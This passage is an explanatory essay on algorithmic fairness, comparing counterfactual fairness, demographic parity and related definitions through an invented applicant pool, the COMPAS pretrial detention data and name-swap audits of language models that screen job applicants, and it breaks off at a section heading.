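d(i, j) = |U(i) − U(j)| / 9

Any two applicants' chances under Rule 2 differ by exactly this distance, which is the most the definition allows, so Rule 2 passes. Rule 1 fails because it accepts a member of M with ability 5 and rejects a member of F with the same ability, though the distance between them is 0. A metric that measured distance by raw test scores would rule out both rules, because Rule 2 gives different chances to people with the same score and Rule 1 treats scores of 7 and 8 as differently as possible.

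The choice between certificates and ability depends on why the groups' scores differ, as Binns argued about individual and group fairness in general. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) takes up that argument and proposes correcting the data before training, so that they describe a fairer imagined world. In the pool, this would mean taking four points off M's scores and awarding the certificates again, to 300 people in each group. A programme that accepted the 600 certificate holders would satisfy both counterfactual fairness and conditional demographic parity with the corrected certificate as the explanatory variable.

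The conflict disappears only because the explanatory variable has changed. The same policy would reject 400 members of M with real certificates while admitting every certificate holder in F. Someone who thinks the original certificate is a legitimate reason for different outcomes would still object.

### Only an equal lottery passes every test

Could some cleverer rule satisfy all three definitions with the original certificate? Counterfactual fairness requires members of M and F with the same ability to have the same chance, so any counterfactually fair rule for this pool has the form p(u), the chance of a place at ability u. Suppose that the rule also never favours lower ability:

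p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(10)

*Low* is the average of p(1) to p(3), *mid* the average of p(4) to p(7), and *high* the average of p(8) to p(10).

Among certificate holders, F's acceptance rate is *high* and M's is (4 × *mid* + 3 × *high*)/7. These are equal only if *mid* = *high*. Since p never falls,

*mid* ≤ p(7) ≤ p(8) ≤ *high*

and if the two ends are equal, everything between them is equal too. But *mid* can equal p(7), the largest of its four terms, only if all four are the same. Likewise, *high* can equal p(8), the smallest of its three terms, only if those three are the same. The chance is therefore constant from ability 4 to ability 10.

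Among people without certificates, M's rate is *low* and F's is (3 × *low* + 4 × *mid*)/7. These rates are equal only if *low* = *mid*. By the same argument, the chance is constant from ability 1 to ability 7. The two ranges overlap, so everybody has the same chance.

An equal lottery also passes fairness through awareness under any metric, because everyone has the same chance. It is therefore the only rule of this kind that satisfies all three definitions, and it does not use ability, test scores or certificates.

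The assumption about lower ability is necessary. If a rule raised applicants' chances evenly from 0 to 100% within each of the three ability bands, the average would be 50% in every band, so the rule would pass both counterfactual fairness and conditional demographic parity. But it would guarantee a place to someone with ability 3 and reject someone with ability 4.

The definitions conflict here because both ability and schooling affect who gets a certificate. Certificate holders in F have an average ability of 9, against 7 for those in M, so a rule that rewards ability will treat the two sets of certificate holders differently. This conflict is separate from the impossibility theorems about error rates, because the pool contains no outcome to predict.

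### Equal rates with every decision reversed

Rule 2 is counterfactually fair and also satisfies ordinary demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that a rule that satisfies one definition nearly always satisfies the other. Silva (2024), a co-author of "Counterfactual Fairness", denies this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

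Rule 3 helps to judge the dispute. It accepts members of M with an ability above 5 and members of F with an ability of 5 or below. This is exactly half of each group, so demographic parity holds, but all 2,000 applicants would have had the opposite result if they had belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues warned that equal averages can hide strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half.

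Rosenblatt and Witter prove one theorem for each direction. To derive parity from counterfactual fairness, they assume that background variables are independent of group membership. If a rule depends only on background variables, and both groups have the same mix of these, both groups must get the same mix of decisions. In the pool, any rule of the form p(u) accepts equal shares of M and F because each group has 100 people at every level of ability.

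This direction holds, and Silva accepts it for the basic version of the definition under the same assumption. Bhadane and colleagues prove it for Berkeley, assuming that no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and admission. Under that assumption, the 15-point gap between men and women across the six departments would alone show that admissions were not counterfactually fair, however even-handed each department was. The gap would not show this under a path-dependent version of the definition that allowed differences arising from the choice of department.

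For the other direction, Rosenblatt and Witter prove that a trivial modification makes any rule with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Their proof uses the rule's own decision as the background variable. To apply the proof to Rule 3, we can call an applicant "suitable" if Rule 3 would accept them. Half of each group is suitable, so suitability is independent of group membership. A new rule that accepts every suitable applicant depends only on suitability, so it counts as counterfactually fair. Yet it makes the same 2,000 decisions as Rule 3.

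Group membership helps to determine suitability in this pool, so it is a mistake to treat suitability as a background variable. A member of M with ability 8 is suitable but would not have been suitable in F. Silva calls the mistake reification, which here means treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter do state openly that they are considering someone who has a rule but no causal model, and who is free to build any model.

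Such a person could even find a model that fits the data. In the following one, V is a background variable that runs from 1 to 10, with 100 people at each level in each group:

score = 11 − V for members of F

score = V + 4 for members of M

This gives the same test scores as the original model, but the strongest applicants in M would have been the weakest in F. Rule 3 accepts members of M who score 10 or more and members of F who score 5 or less. In both groups, these are the applicants with V of 6 or more, so Rule 3 is counterfactually fair under this model. One can construct a similar model for any rule that has equal rates and involves no randomness, by assuming that everyone it accepts would also have been accepted in the other group.

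Kusner and colleagues require a causal model that people can defend from what they know about the world. Without that requirement, programmes could choose their causal models after choosing their rules, and counterfactual fairness would require little more than parity. Nobody would defend this model, so Silva is right that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness.

### When parity is enough

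Rule 3 is perverse, but a sensible rule with equal rates can also fail to be counterfactually fair. In Silva's counterexample, test scores follow a bell curve in each group. The rule rates each applicant by how many standard deviations their score lies above their own group's average, which gives both groups the same distribution of ratings. Whether the rule is also counterfactually fair depends on the correlation, ρ, between a person's score in one group and the score the same person would have had in the other.

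If ρ = 1, people would have held the same place in the other group, and so received the same rating. If ρ = 0.5, someone two standard deviations above the average in M would, on average, have been one standard deviation above the average in F. As with the rival models of Dana's scores, no experiment can show which value is right.

In the pool ρ is 1, because schooling adds the same four points to everyone's score. Parity then achieves a great deal. Suppose the programme makes each applicant's chance a fixed amount plus k times their score, with an adjustment of m for members of M. The average scores are 9.5 in M and 5.5 in F, so equal rates require

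9.5k + m = 5.5k

which gives m = −4k. The adjustment takes back exactly the four points that better schooling added, and the rule depends on ability alone. A programme that had never heard of counterfactual fairness would have achieved it by equalising the rates.

Silva works through a similar case with bell-shaped scores and argues that whether the rule is fair depends mostly on the causal assumptions. If schooling had changed the order in which people ranked, the same data could have led to the same formula, but the rule would have been unfair.

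### The experiment on law students

Rosenblatt and Witter also tested their claim on the law school records. They compared versions of the three levels in "Counterfactual Fairness" with an ordinary linear model and two simple corrections to it, neither of which requires a causal model. The first correction measures how many standard deviations each student's forecast is from their group's average and converts this to the scale of the whole population. The second finds the student's rank within the group and assigns the forecast at the same rank in the whole population.

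They divided the students into four groups by race and sex and ran a statistical test for differences between the groups' forecasts. A very small p-value is strong evidence of a difference, while a large one means only that the test found none.

| Method | Error (RMSE) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear model | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.95 |
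| Level 3 | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Correction by average | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Correction by rank | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Both corrections had smaller errors than level 2, the only level whose forecasts passed the parity test. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that these simple methods outperform all three levels in fairness, accuracy and efficiency, although level 3 had a smaller error than either correction.

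Silva objects to how they implemented the levels. Their level 1 used test scores and grades but not race or sex, which is fairness through unawareness. The original level 1 could not have used test scores or grades. Silva also calls it meaningless to say that level 3 satisfies counterfactual fairness but fails parity when its causal model may be wrong.

The level 3 result is more useful than this suggests. Subtracting group averages can leave the groups' residuals with different distributions, and Rosenblatt and Witter found strong evidence that the LSAT residuals were related to race and sex, a relationship that level 3's equations rule out. Their test can show that a causal model of this kind does not fit, although it cannot establish that a forecast is counterfactually fair.

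The two papers also disagree about individual students. Rosenblatt and Witter picked 40 Black men at random and compared how the methods ranked them. The simple corrections necessarily kept the ordinary model's order, while the three levels gave very different orders. Rosenblatt and Witter propose that a fair method should preserve the order within each group, since someone who does better than another person under the same unfair conditions should also do better without those conditions.

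Silva replies that methods using different information will rank people differently when the data predict grades poorly. To show this, Silva applied the rank correction once to the ordinary model's forecasts and once to the students' actual first-year grades. These two "fair" orders of 40 Black students also agreed poorly. Matching the ordinary model's order is therefore weak evidence that a method is fair. The choice of method still matters to the students, because a law school could change who gets in by choosing between methods that each have a claim to be fair.

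### Who applies in the first place

Even the sound half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument holds only if ability is independent of group among the people who apply. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) examine when this is plausible in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. They call the condition ignorability, and it normally holds in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment. For law school applicants, it would mean that the men, had they been born female, would all still have applied and would have looked just like the women who did. In the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have gone had they been women.

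Suppose the 300 members of F with abilities from 1 to 3 are discouraged and don't apply. The remaining 700 have an average ability of 7, and Rule 2 now accepts 67% of them and still 50% of M. It treats each applicant as it did before and remains counterfactually fair, but it no longer satisfies parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove that if the true model satisfies ignorability in the general population, ignorability must also hold among applicants for all counterfactually fair rules to satisfy parity among them.

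A programme that lacked the four-point figure for schooling and treated ability as independent of group would make a further mistake. It would attribute only 2.5 points to schooling, the difference between the average scores of 9.5 in M and 7 in F. After that adjustment, a member of M with ability 5 has a score of 6.5 and an equally able member of F has a score of 5. The averages are now equal, but the counterfactuals are wrong. Fawkes and colleagues argue that many attempts at counterfactual fairness end this way, with demographic parity and no causal guarantee.

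Fawkes and colleagues also found a real dataset that rules out the usual assumption, ignorability. The Adult income records include everyone in a census sample who met fixed conditions, such as working a positive number of hours. Women in the general population were only about 0.48 times as likely as men to be included. If the included men and women were comparable in the way ignorability requires, a woman certain to be included would have been about twice as likely to be included had she been a man, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 100%. This argument treats sex at birth as random in the general population. Fawkes and colleagues do not extend it to race, because a child's race is correlated at birth with the family's wealth, education and neighbourhood.

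One of their examples is an applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. Someone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, but a model fitted only to applicants would compare that person with an average applicant without the disability. Silva answers that a counterfactually fair predictor need not make this comparison. If the causal model assumes that nobody would score lower without the disability, then of two applicants with equal scores, the disabled one will get a prediction at least as high as the other's.

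In the reduced pool both are partly right. At a score of 8, the programme puts a member of F 2.5 points ahead of a member of M, so it gives credit for overcoming worse schooling. The credit should have been four points, and it is smaller because the pool leaves out the people who never applied.

### Matching a group measure to the source of the bias

Counterfactuals cannot be observed, so it would help to know which group comparison could stand in for them. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, use the causal graph to derive conditions under which a comparison can do so. They separate out the part of an applicant's data that group membership does not affect, which in the pool is ability. A counterfactually fair rule can depend only on that part, so it will satisfy a group measure if ability is unrelated to group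 among the people the measure compares.

Demographic parity compares all applicants, among whom ability is unrelated to group, while conditional demographic parity compares certificate holders, among whom ability and group are related. The certificate is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, in this case schooling and ability. Selecting people by a collider makes its causes related even if they were independent. A member of F who has a certificate despite worse schooling must have high ability. The conflict would not arise if the programme used an explanatory variable unrelated to either schooling or ability, such as the month of application.

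Anthis and Veitch apply their result to three common sources of bias, each of which makes counterfactual fairness equivalent to a different measure:

- Measurement error matches demographic parity. For example, the police may record crimes by one race more often, although race does not affect who commits them.
- Selection on the outcome matches equalised odds. For example, a hospital may have laboratory results mainly for people who are ill or well off.
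- Selection on the predictors matches equal calibration. For example, a bank may have repayment records only for the kind of people who choose to bank there.

These equivalences assume that group membership and the outcome are related only through the bias in question. They would not apply if, say, poorer schooling made some people less able to do the job.

To test the theory, Anthis and Veitch added an artificial protected attribute to the Adult data and introduced each bias in turn. They trained an ordinary model on the attribute and the other data. For each person, they then averaged the model's predictions with the attribute set to 0 and to 1. The table gives the difference between the two groups on each measure, where zero means they are equal.

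| Bias introduced | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.13 | −0.002 | 0.22 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

In every case the gap nearly vanishes for the predicted measure and remains for the other two. In the first case, the fair predictor was also more accurate than the ordinary one on data without the measurement error (82.0% against 80.3%), although the ordinary one had done better on the biased data.

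The experiment checks only that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies the matching measure. An auditor would usually want to infer counterfactual fairness from an equal measure. Rule 3 is a counterexample to that inference, because its rates are equal but changing an applicant's group always reverses the decision. Anthis and Veitch exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel out exactly. In Rule 3, belonging to F causes able people to lose places and less able people to gain them, and the two effects cancel.

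Researchers often defend faithfulness by saying that an exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence. Fawkes and colleagues mention the objection that in biology and policy some effects exist to balance others. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) likewise warns that faithfulness can be too strict an assumption. The assumption is especially doubtful in a fairness audit, because a firm that must show equal rates has a reason to adjust its rule until the effects cancel. Equal rates are therefore weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness when the firm was aiming for them.

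### If schooling helps some people more than others

Counterfactual fairness is unusually easy to satisfy in this pool because schooling adds the same four points to every score in M. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that without such regularity the definition can rule out every policy except an equal lottery, even when conditional demographic parity isn't also required.

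If the effect of schooling varies so much that a person with any given score in one group might have had any score in the other, counterfactual fairness requires every applicant to have the same chance of a place, whatever their score. Suppose the highest chance is 90%, for members of M who score 14. Their average chance over all the scores they might have had in F must also be 90%. Since no chance is higher than 90%, every score in F must carry a 90% chance. Any other member of M would have had one of those scores in F, and so a 90% chance, which their chance in M must match.

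Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities, which in turn affected their preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test score, and the best counterfactually fair policy was to admit everyone with the same probability. A different policy would have admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates. Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem has an exception for a constant shift in scores, like the one in the pool of 2,000, but they expect such shifts to be rare in practice.

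Silva's example with bell-shaped scores leads to the same result. If ρ is between −1 and 1, the only counterfactually fair rule based on group and score alone is an equal lottery. Rule 2 therefore assumes much more than that schooling helped M by four points on average.

Silva argues that counterfactual fairness was never meant to achieve goals such as diversity. It limits the information that a prediction may use, and a college can pursue its other aims when it turns predictions into decisions. But if a college applies the limit strictly and its applicants' counterfactual scores vary in this way, it has no useful prediction on which to base its decisions.

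Silva takes more seriously the objection that a fair prediction does not remove the disadvantage. Under Rule 2, a member of F with ability 7 has a better chance than a member of M with ability 6, but would start the programme with a score of 7 against 10. If the course is hard for people with low scores, the programme may be setting that person up to fail. Silva argues that institutions should share the burden of failure, for instance by helping struggling students transfer to another course, or by using public money to cover part of a lender's risk. Without such help, Rule 2 would leave the burden on the applicants who had the worse schooling.

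## Pretrial detention in Broward County: what parity costs and when it needs race

A court that uses a forecast to decide who waits for trial in jail can detain someone who would have committed no crime, or release someone who then commits one. The invented training programme could not make such errors because it had no outcome to predict. Judges in Broward County, Florida, received risk scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending and does not use race as an input. In May 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

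ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores from 2013 and 2014 with what defendants did over the next two years. It counts a new arrest as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
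| Low risk, among those who reoffended (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its objection on the two middle rows. Northpointe defended its program with the last row, because a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both races. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, but looks very different to defendants whom the program wrongly labels as future criminals.

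*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how the journalists had built their dataset, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36% to 45%. The mistake makes the first and last rows unreliable but had little effect on the error rates in the middle rows.

### Why both sides could be right

A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Suppose an invented program gives only two scores. In both groups, 60% of people with the high score and 20% of people with the low score reoffend. The groups have 1,000 members each, and their base rates, the shares who reoffend, are 50% and 30%. These figures determine everything else:

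| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Low score, reoffend | 50 | 150 |
| Low score, do not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 100/700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50/500 = 10% | 150/300 = 50% |

Half of group 1 can reoffend only if three quarters of its members have the high score, compared with a quarter of group 0. Many of the additional high scores go to people who will not reoffend.

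Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expresses the constraint in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of its high scorers who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Northpointe could have given Black defendants the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants, but COMPAS would then have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

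Comparing defendants with similar records narrows the gap but does not remove it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores with any number of values. They require calibration in each group and equal average scores across the groups, separately for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The theorem also covers scores that people assign.

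Demographic parity has a similar conflict with equalised odds, the rule that both error rates must be the same across groups. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from the share of a group that a model selects:

share selected = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selected shares are equal only when

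(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

So either the base rates are equal, or the model selects people with the outcome no more often than people without it, as a lottery would. In an example invented by Bargh and colleagues, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay their mortgages on time. A bank that shortlists 70% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in both groups shortlists 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The bank could instead shortlist 30% of each group, but one way of doing so gives bad payers a 10% chance of being shortlisted if they are experienced and a 26% chance if they are young. Bargh and colleagues warn that an auditor without repayment records would see only that the bank shortlisted 30% of each group.

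### What each kind of parity cost

The theorems establish that some definitions conflict, but a court also needs to know how much it would lose by choosing one of them. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated this from Broward County's records. They give every rule a value, which they call its immediate utility:

share of defendants whose violent crime detention prevents − c × share of defendants detained

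The constant c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If c is 0.25, the court is willing to detain four people to prevent one such crime. Without any fairness requirement, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of race.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied 3,377 Black and white defendants who either were arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years at liberty without such an arrest. They trained their own model to predict violent crime, as measured by these arrests, from everything in the file except race. It ranked defendants slightly more accurately than COMPAS did, and adding race did not improve it. They then looked for the rule that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, first with no other requirement and then under each of three definitions of fairness. For conditional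 demographic parity, they accepted only one explanatory variable, the number of prior convictions, grouped as none, one or two, three or four, and five or more.

They repeated the exercise on 100 random splits of the data, choosing thresholds using 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest. A "low-risk" detainee is someone the unrestricted rule would have released.

| Requirement | Low-risk people among detainees | Estimated rise in violent crime |
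|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional demographic parity | 10% | 4% |

Since the number of detainees is fixed, every low-risk person in jail takes the place of a riskier person who goes free. Of every 1,000 defendants, 300 are detained, and 51 of those would be low-risk under demographic parity, compared with 30 under conditional parity.

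A drawback of the unrestricted rule is racial disparity in detention. With one threshold for everyone, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Conditional parity appears to increase violent crime the least, partly because of the chosen explanatory variable. The increase would be zero if the court accepted everything in the file as a legitimate reason, and 9% if it accepted nothing. The 4% estimate therefore depends on a particular view about prior convictions and is of little use for judging other versions of conditional parity.

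### A threshold for each race and record

At Berkeley, conditional demographic parity seemed to need group membership only for the audit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the *best* rule under this definition generally needs it for the decision too. The rule detains a defendant when

risk ≥ t(race, number of prior convictions)

with a separate threshold for every combination of the two.

To see why, take defendants with one or two prior convictions, and suppose that half of them are Black, half are white, and c is 25%. The court must detain the same share of each race, and whatever that share is, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people of each race. Suppose it detains a fifth, and that the riskiest fifth have risks above 30% among Black defendants and above 20% among white defendants. The court then releases a Black defendant with a 25% risk and jails a white defendant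 with the same risk and the same number of prior convictions. It cannot apply these thresholds without knowing each defendant's race.

A court can satisfy the definition without using race, for example by detaining everyone with five or more convictions and nobody else, much as Rule 1 accepted everyone with a certificate. But it would have to ignore age and everything else that distinguishes a dangerous defendant from a harmless one with the same number of convictions. Under conditional parity, the court must therefore choose between using race and losing much of its ability to predict. American courts would probably apply their strictest constitutional test to thresholds that depend on race, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues count in favour of the single threshold.

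A single threshold can also hide discrimination. In another example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of each race reoffend, and an official who wants to release every white defendant sets a threshold of 30% for everybody. The official uses arrest records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. These scores are calibrated, yet only Black defendants can score above the threshold. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately. But carelessness could have a similar effect, and a standard statistical model outperformed COMPAS, which suggests that Northpointe had left useful information unused.

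### Arrests and later crimes

All of these estimates use arrests to measure crime. Chouldechova quotes FBI figures according to which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest on record probably did reoffend. This matters most if police catch offenders from one group more often. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants commit a violent crime, and police arrest 60% of the Black offenders but 40% of the white ones. The recorded rates will be 12% and 8%, and a model that fits them will rate Black defendants as 50% more dangerous. Part of the estimated rise in violent crime under parity would then be only a rise in arrests.

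Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is smaller for violent crime. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matches what victims report. This is a reasonable defence of their own estimates, which concern only violent crime, but it is less help to either side in the original dispute over COMPAS, which was mostly about arrests for any offence.

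Immediate utility also leaves out later effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose the word "immediate" for that reason, and they note that, for example, lending more to minorities might eventually spread wealth more productively. The omission could be serious for pretrial detention. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) cites research by Dobbie and colleagues, who found that detention prevents crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend afterwards, with no net effect on crime. If that is true in Broward County, the increases of 4% to 9% are short-term increases that later crimes could cancel out. The formula also treats every detention as equally harmful, although jailing a parent who is the sole carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone without dependants.

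### Changing the conditions instead

Green accepts the mathematics of the impossibility theorems, but his main argument is that they do not limit a court to trading one kind of fairness for another. He thinks the researchers look too narrowly at the moment of decision. A program that predicted crime perfectly would meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants, because past and present discrimination has left more Black people in circumstances that lead to crime. Green also objects to presenting the trade-off as a precise choice between competing values, because this assumes the court must either detain or release.

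Green argues that the theorems are troubling only when the groups reoffend at different rates and the state punishes people for being high-risk. Better access to education, welfare and housing reduces crime and could make the base rates equal, which is one of the exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Governments can also change how they respond to a high score. Green reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without seeing more reoffending, and that others offer high-risk defendants practical support. A false positive that leads to help with housing does much less harm than one that leads to detention.

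A judge can't use any of this to decide today's cases, and equalising base rates could take generations. Changing what happens to high-risk defendants is more practical, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest community supervision as an alternative to jail. Green's argument also highlights an assumption in their experiment. They set the detention rate at 30% because COMPAS gave that share of defendants a score of 5 or more, not because anyone had decided that the county should jail so many people. With a higher threshold, fewer people of either race would be jailed by mistake.

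### Which differences a forecast may repeat

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) look for a position between Northpointe's standard and demographic parity. They borrow business necessity, a defence that American law allows firms against claims of disparate impact, and apply it separately to each route that connects race with a forecast. A route that is a business necessity must contribute exactly as much to the difference between the groups' forecasts as it does to the difference between their real outcomes, and any other route must contribute nothing to the difference in forecasts.

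Earlier path-specific methods had only the first half of this rule, so they let a permitted effect be any size. Under the second half, a program may use criminal records but may not give them more weight than the outcomes justify. The rule leads to demographic parity when it permits no routes and to predictive parity when it permits all of them. Predictive parity, the standard Northpointe relied on, requires that people with the same forecast have the same chance of the predicted outcome, whatever their group.

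Plečko and Bareinboim tried this on the COMPAS data. Their estimates divide the gap between non-white and white defendants into three parts, in percentage points:

| Route | Gap in actual reoffending | Gap in Northpointe's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Through past offences and the current charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Through differences in age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 |
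| Total | 8.2 | 17.5 |

They imagine a court that permits only differences due to age and sex. Northpointe's predictions pass for age and sex, since 3.8 is statistically indistinguishable from 3.2, but fail on the other two routes, which should contribute nothing. If the court also permitted differences due to past offences, it would expect those offences to contribute 5.1 points, so the estimate of 7.7 would still look too high.

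The impossibility result for the two kinds of parity still holds. When Plečko and Bareinboim built predictors for four different sets of permitted routes, the ones that permitted more routes were more accurate and closer to predictive parity, but further from demographic parity. The method gives a court a series of intermediate positions and a way to state which one it has taken, but the court still has to decide which routes to permit. The method also assumes no hidden common causes and uses arrests to measure "actual reoffending". If a court permitted the route through past offences, any bias in policing along that route would enter the forecast.

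### Policies that every decision-maker would reject

A county might accept 9% more violent crime as the price of equal detention rates. Nilforoshan and colleagues, whose simulated college could satisfy counterfactual fairness only with a lottery, prove that causal definitions usually impose a cost without such a benefit in return. They consider a range of people who might run the college, all of whom value admitting an applicant at

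chance of graduating if admitted + λ, if the applicant belongs to the disadvantaged group

(and at the chance of graduating alone for everyone else). These people differ only in λ, the weight they give to diversity, which can be zero or any positive number. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they all prefer some other policy within the same limit on places. Under mild technical conditions, every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or its path-specific versions is strongly Pareto dominated for almost every possible population of applicants.

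The same is true of counterfactual equalised odds, which requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and again among those who would not. A policy that is not dominated must rank the applicants of each race by their chance of graduating and admit those above a cut-off for that race. With two races, the number of places and the requirement of equal rates among applicants who would graduate fix both cut-offs, so the rates among the other applicants will match only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that ordinary equalised odds has the same defect.

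The path-specific versions can have stranger results. If the simulated college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection with race, a policy that satisfied the definition could use age but not test scores. It might admit people based on age alone.

In the Broward County estimates, the best rule under demographic parity has one risk threshold for each race, which is the form that an undominated policy must take. The best rule under conditional parity has thresholds that also vary with prior convictions, so it may release a Black defendant with a 33% risk and five convictions while detaining another with a 28% risk and none. The county could detain the same number of people of each race and prevent more violent crime by ignoring the four bins of prior convictions and ranking defendants by risk within each race. Someone who cared only about crime and the number of people detained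 from each race would therefore never choose conditional parity, even though it had the smallest estimated increase in violent crime of the three definitions.

Its supporters also believe that people with the same record should face the same odds whatever their race. Supporters of counterfactual fairness object to a decision that would have been different had the person belonged to another group, even if it produces more graduates and a more diverse college. The people in Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem give no weight to either concern, so their unanimity is a reason to ask what a causal definition achieves for the individual, and whether that is worth losing the graduates and places.

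## Language models that screen job applicants: what changing a name tests

Anyone who suspects that a program's decision depends on an applicant's group can change the name on the application and run the program again. Employers increasingly read CVs with large language models, which are programs that respond to written instructions called prompts. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells such screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

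To audit a language model that screens job applicants, a researcher puts a name on a CV, asks the model whether to interview the candidate, then asks again with a name associated with another group. Researchers audited human employers this way long before they audited software. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and CVs with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

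Some people call changing the name on a CV a test of counterfactual fairness. Google's machine learning lesson *Fairness* applies the term to examples that are "identical in all respects, except a given sensitive attribute" and receive the same prediction. Its illustration compares two different students with the same qualifications. Kusner and colleagues' definition instead compares each person with their own counterfactual self, whose CV may differ in anything that group membership influenced.

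### One CV, two tests

Maria, an invented applicant, left university nine years ago. She has worked for seven of those years and spent the other two looking after her children. One screener gives 10 points for each year of work and deducts 5 for each year out of work, so Maria scores 60. If an auditor changes her name to Mark, the score is still 60.

Now assume a simple causal model in which every woman loses two years of work to childcare and men lose none. If Maria had been a man, her CV would show nine years of work and no gap, and she would have scored 90. A second screener corrects for this by adding 30 points to every woman's score.

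| CV | Years worked | Years out | First screener | Second screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's own | 7 | 2 | 60 | 90 |
| The same CV under the name Mark | 7 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Maria's CV had she been a man | 9 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The first screener passes the name test and fails counterfactual fairness. The second does the opposite.

The name test leaves Maria's jobs and her gap unchanged, so a model can pass it however much sex influences the decision through them. An employer who thinks experience is a legitimate reason for different outcomes may want this test, but passing it does not establish counterfactual fairness.

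Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) brought the method to text classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, where they studied software that detects abusive comments. One model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They named their test counterfactual *token* fairness, after the words it swaps, and called it more limited than the general definition of counterfactual fairness. Because the test changes words rather than people, it avoids the objection that nobody can manipulate a person's race.

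### What the audits found

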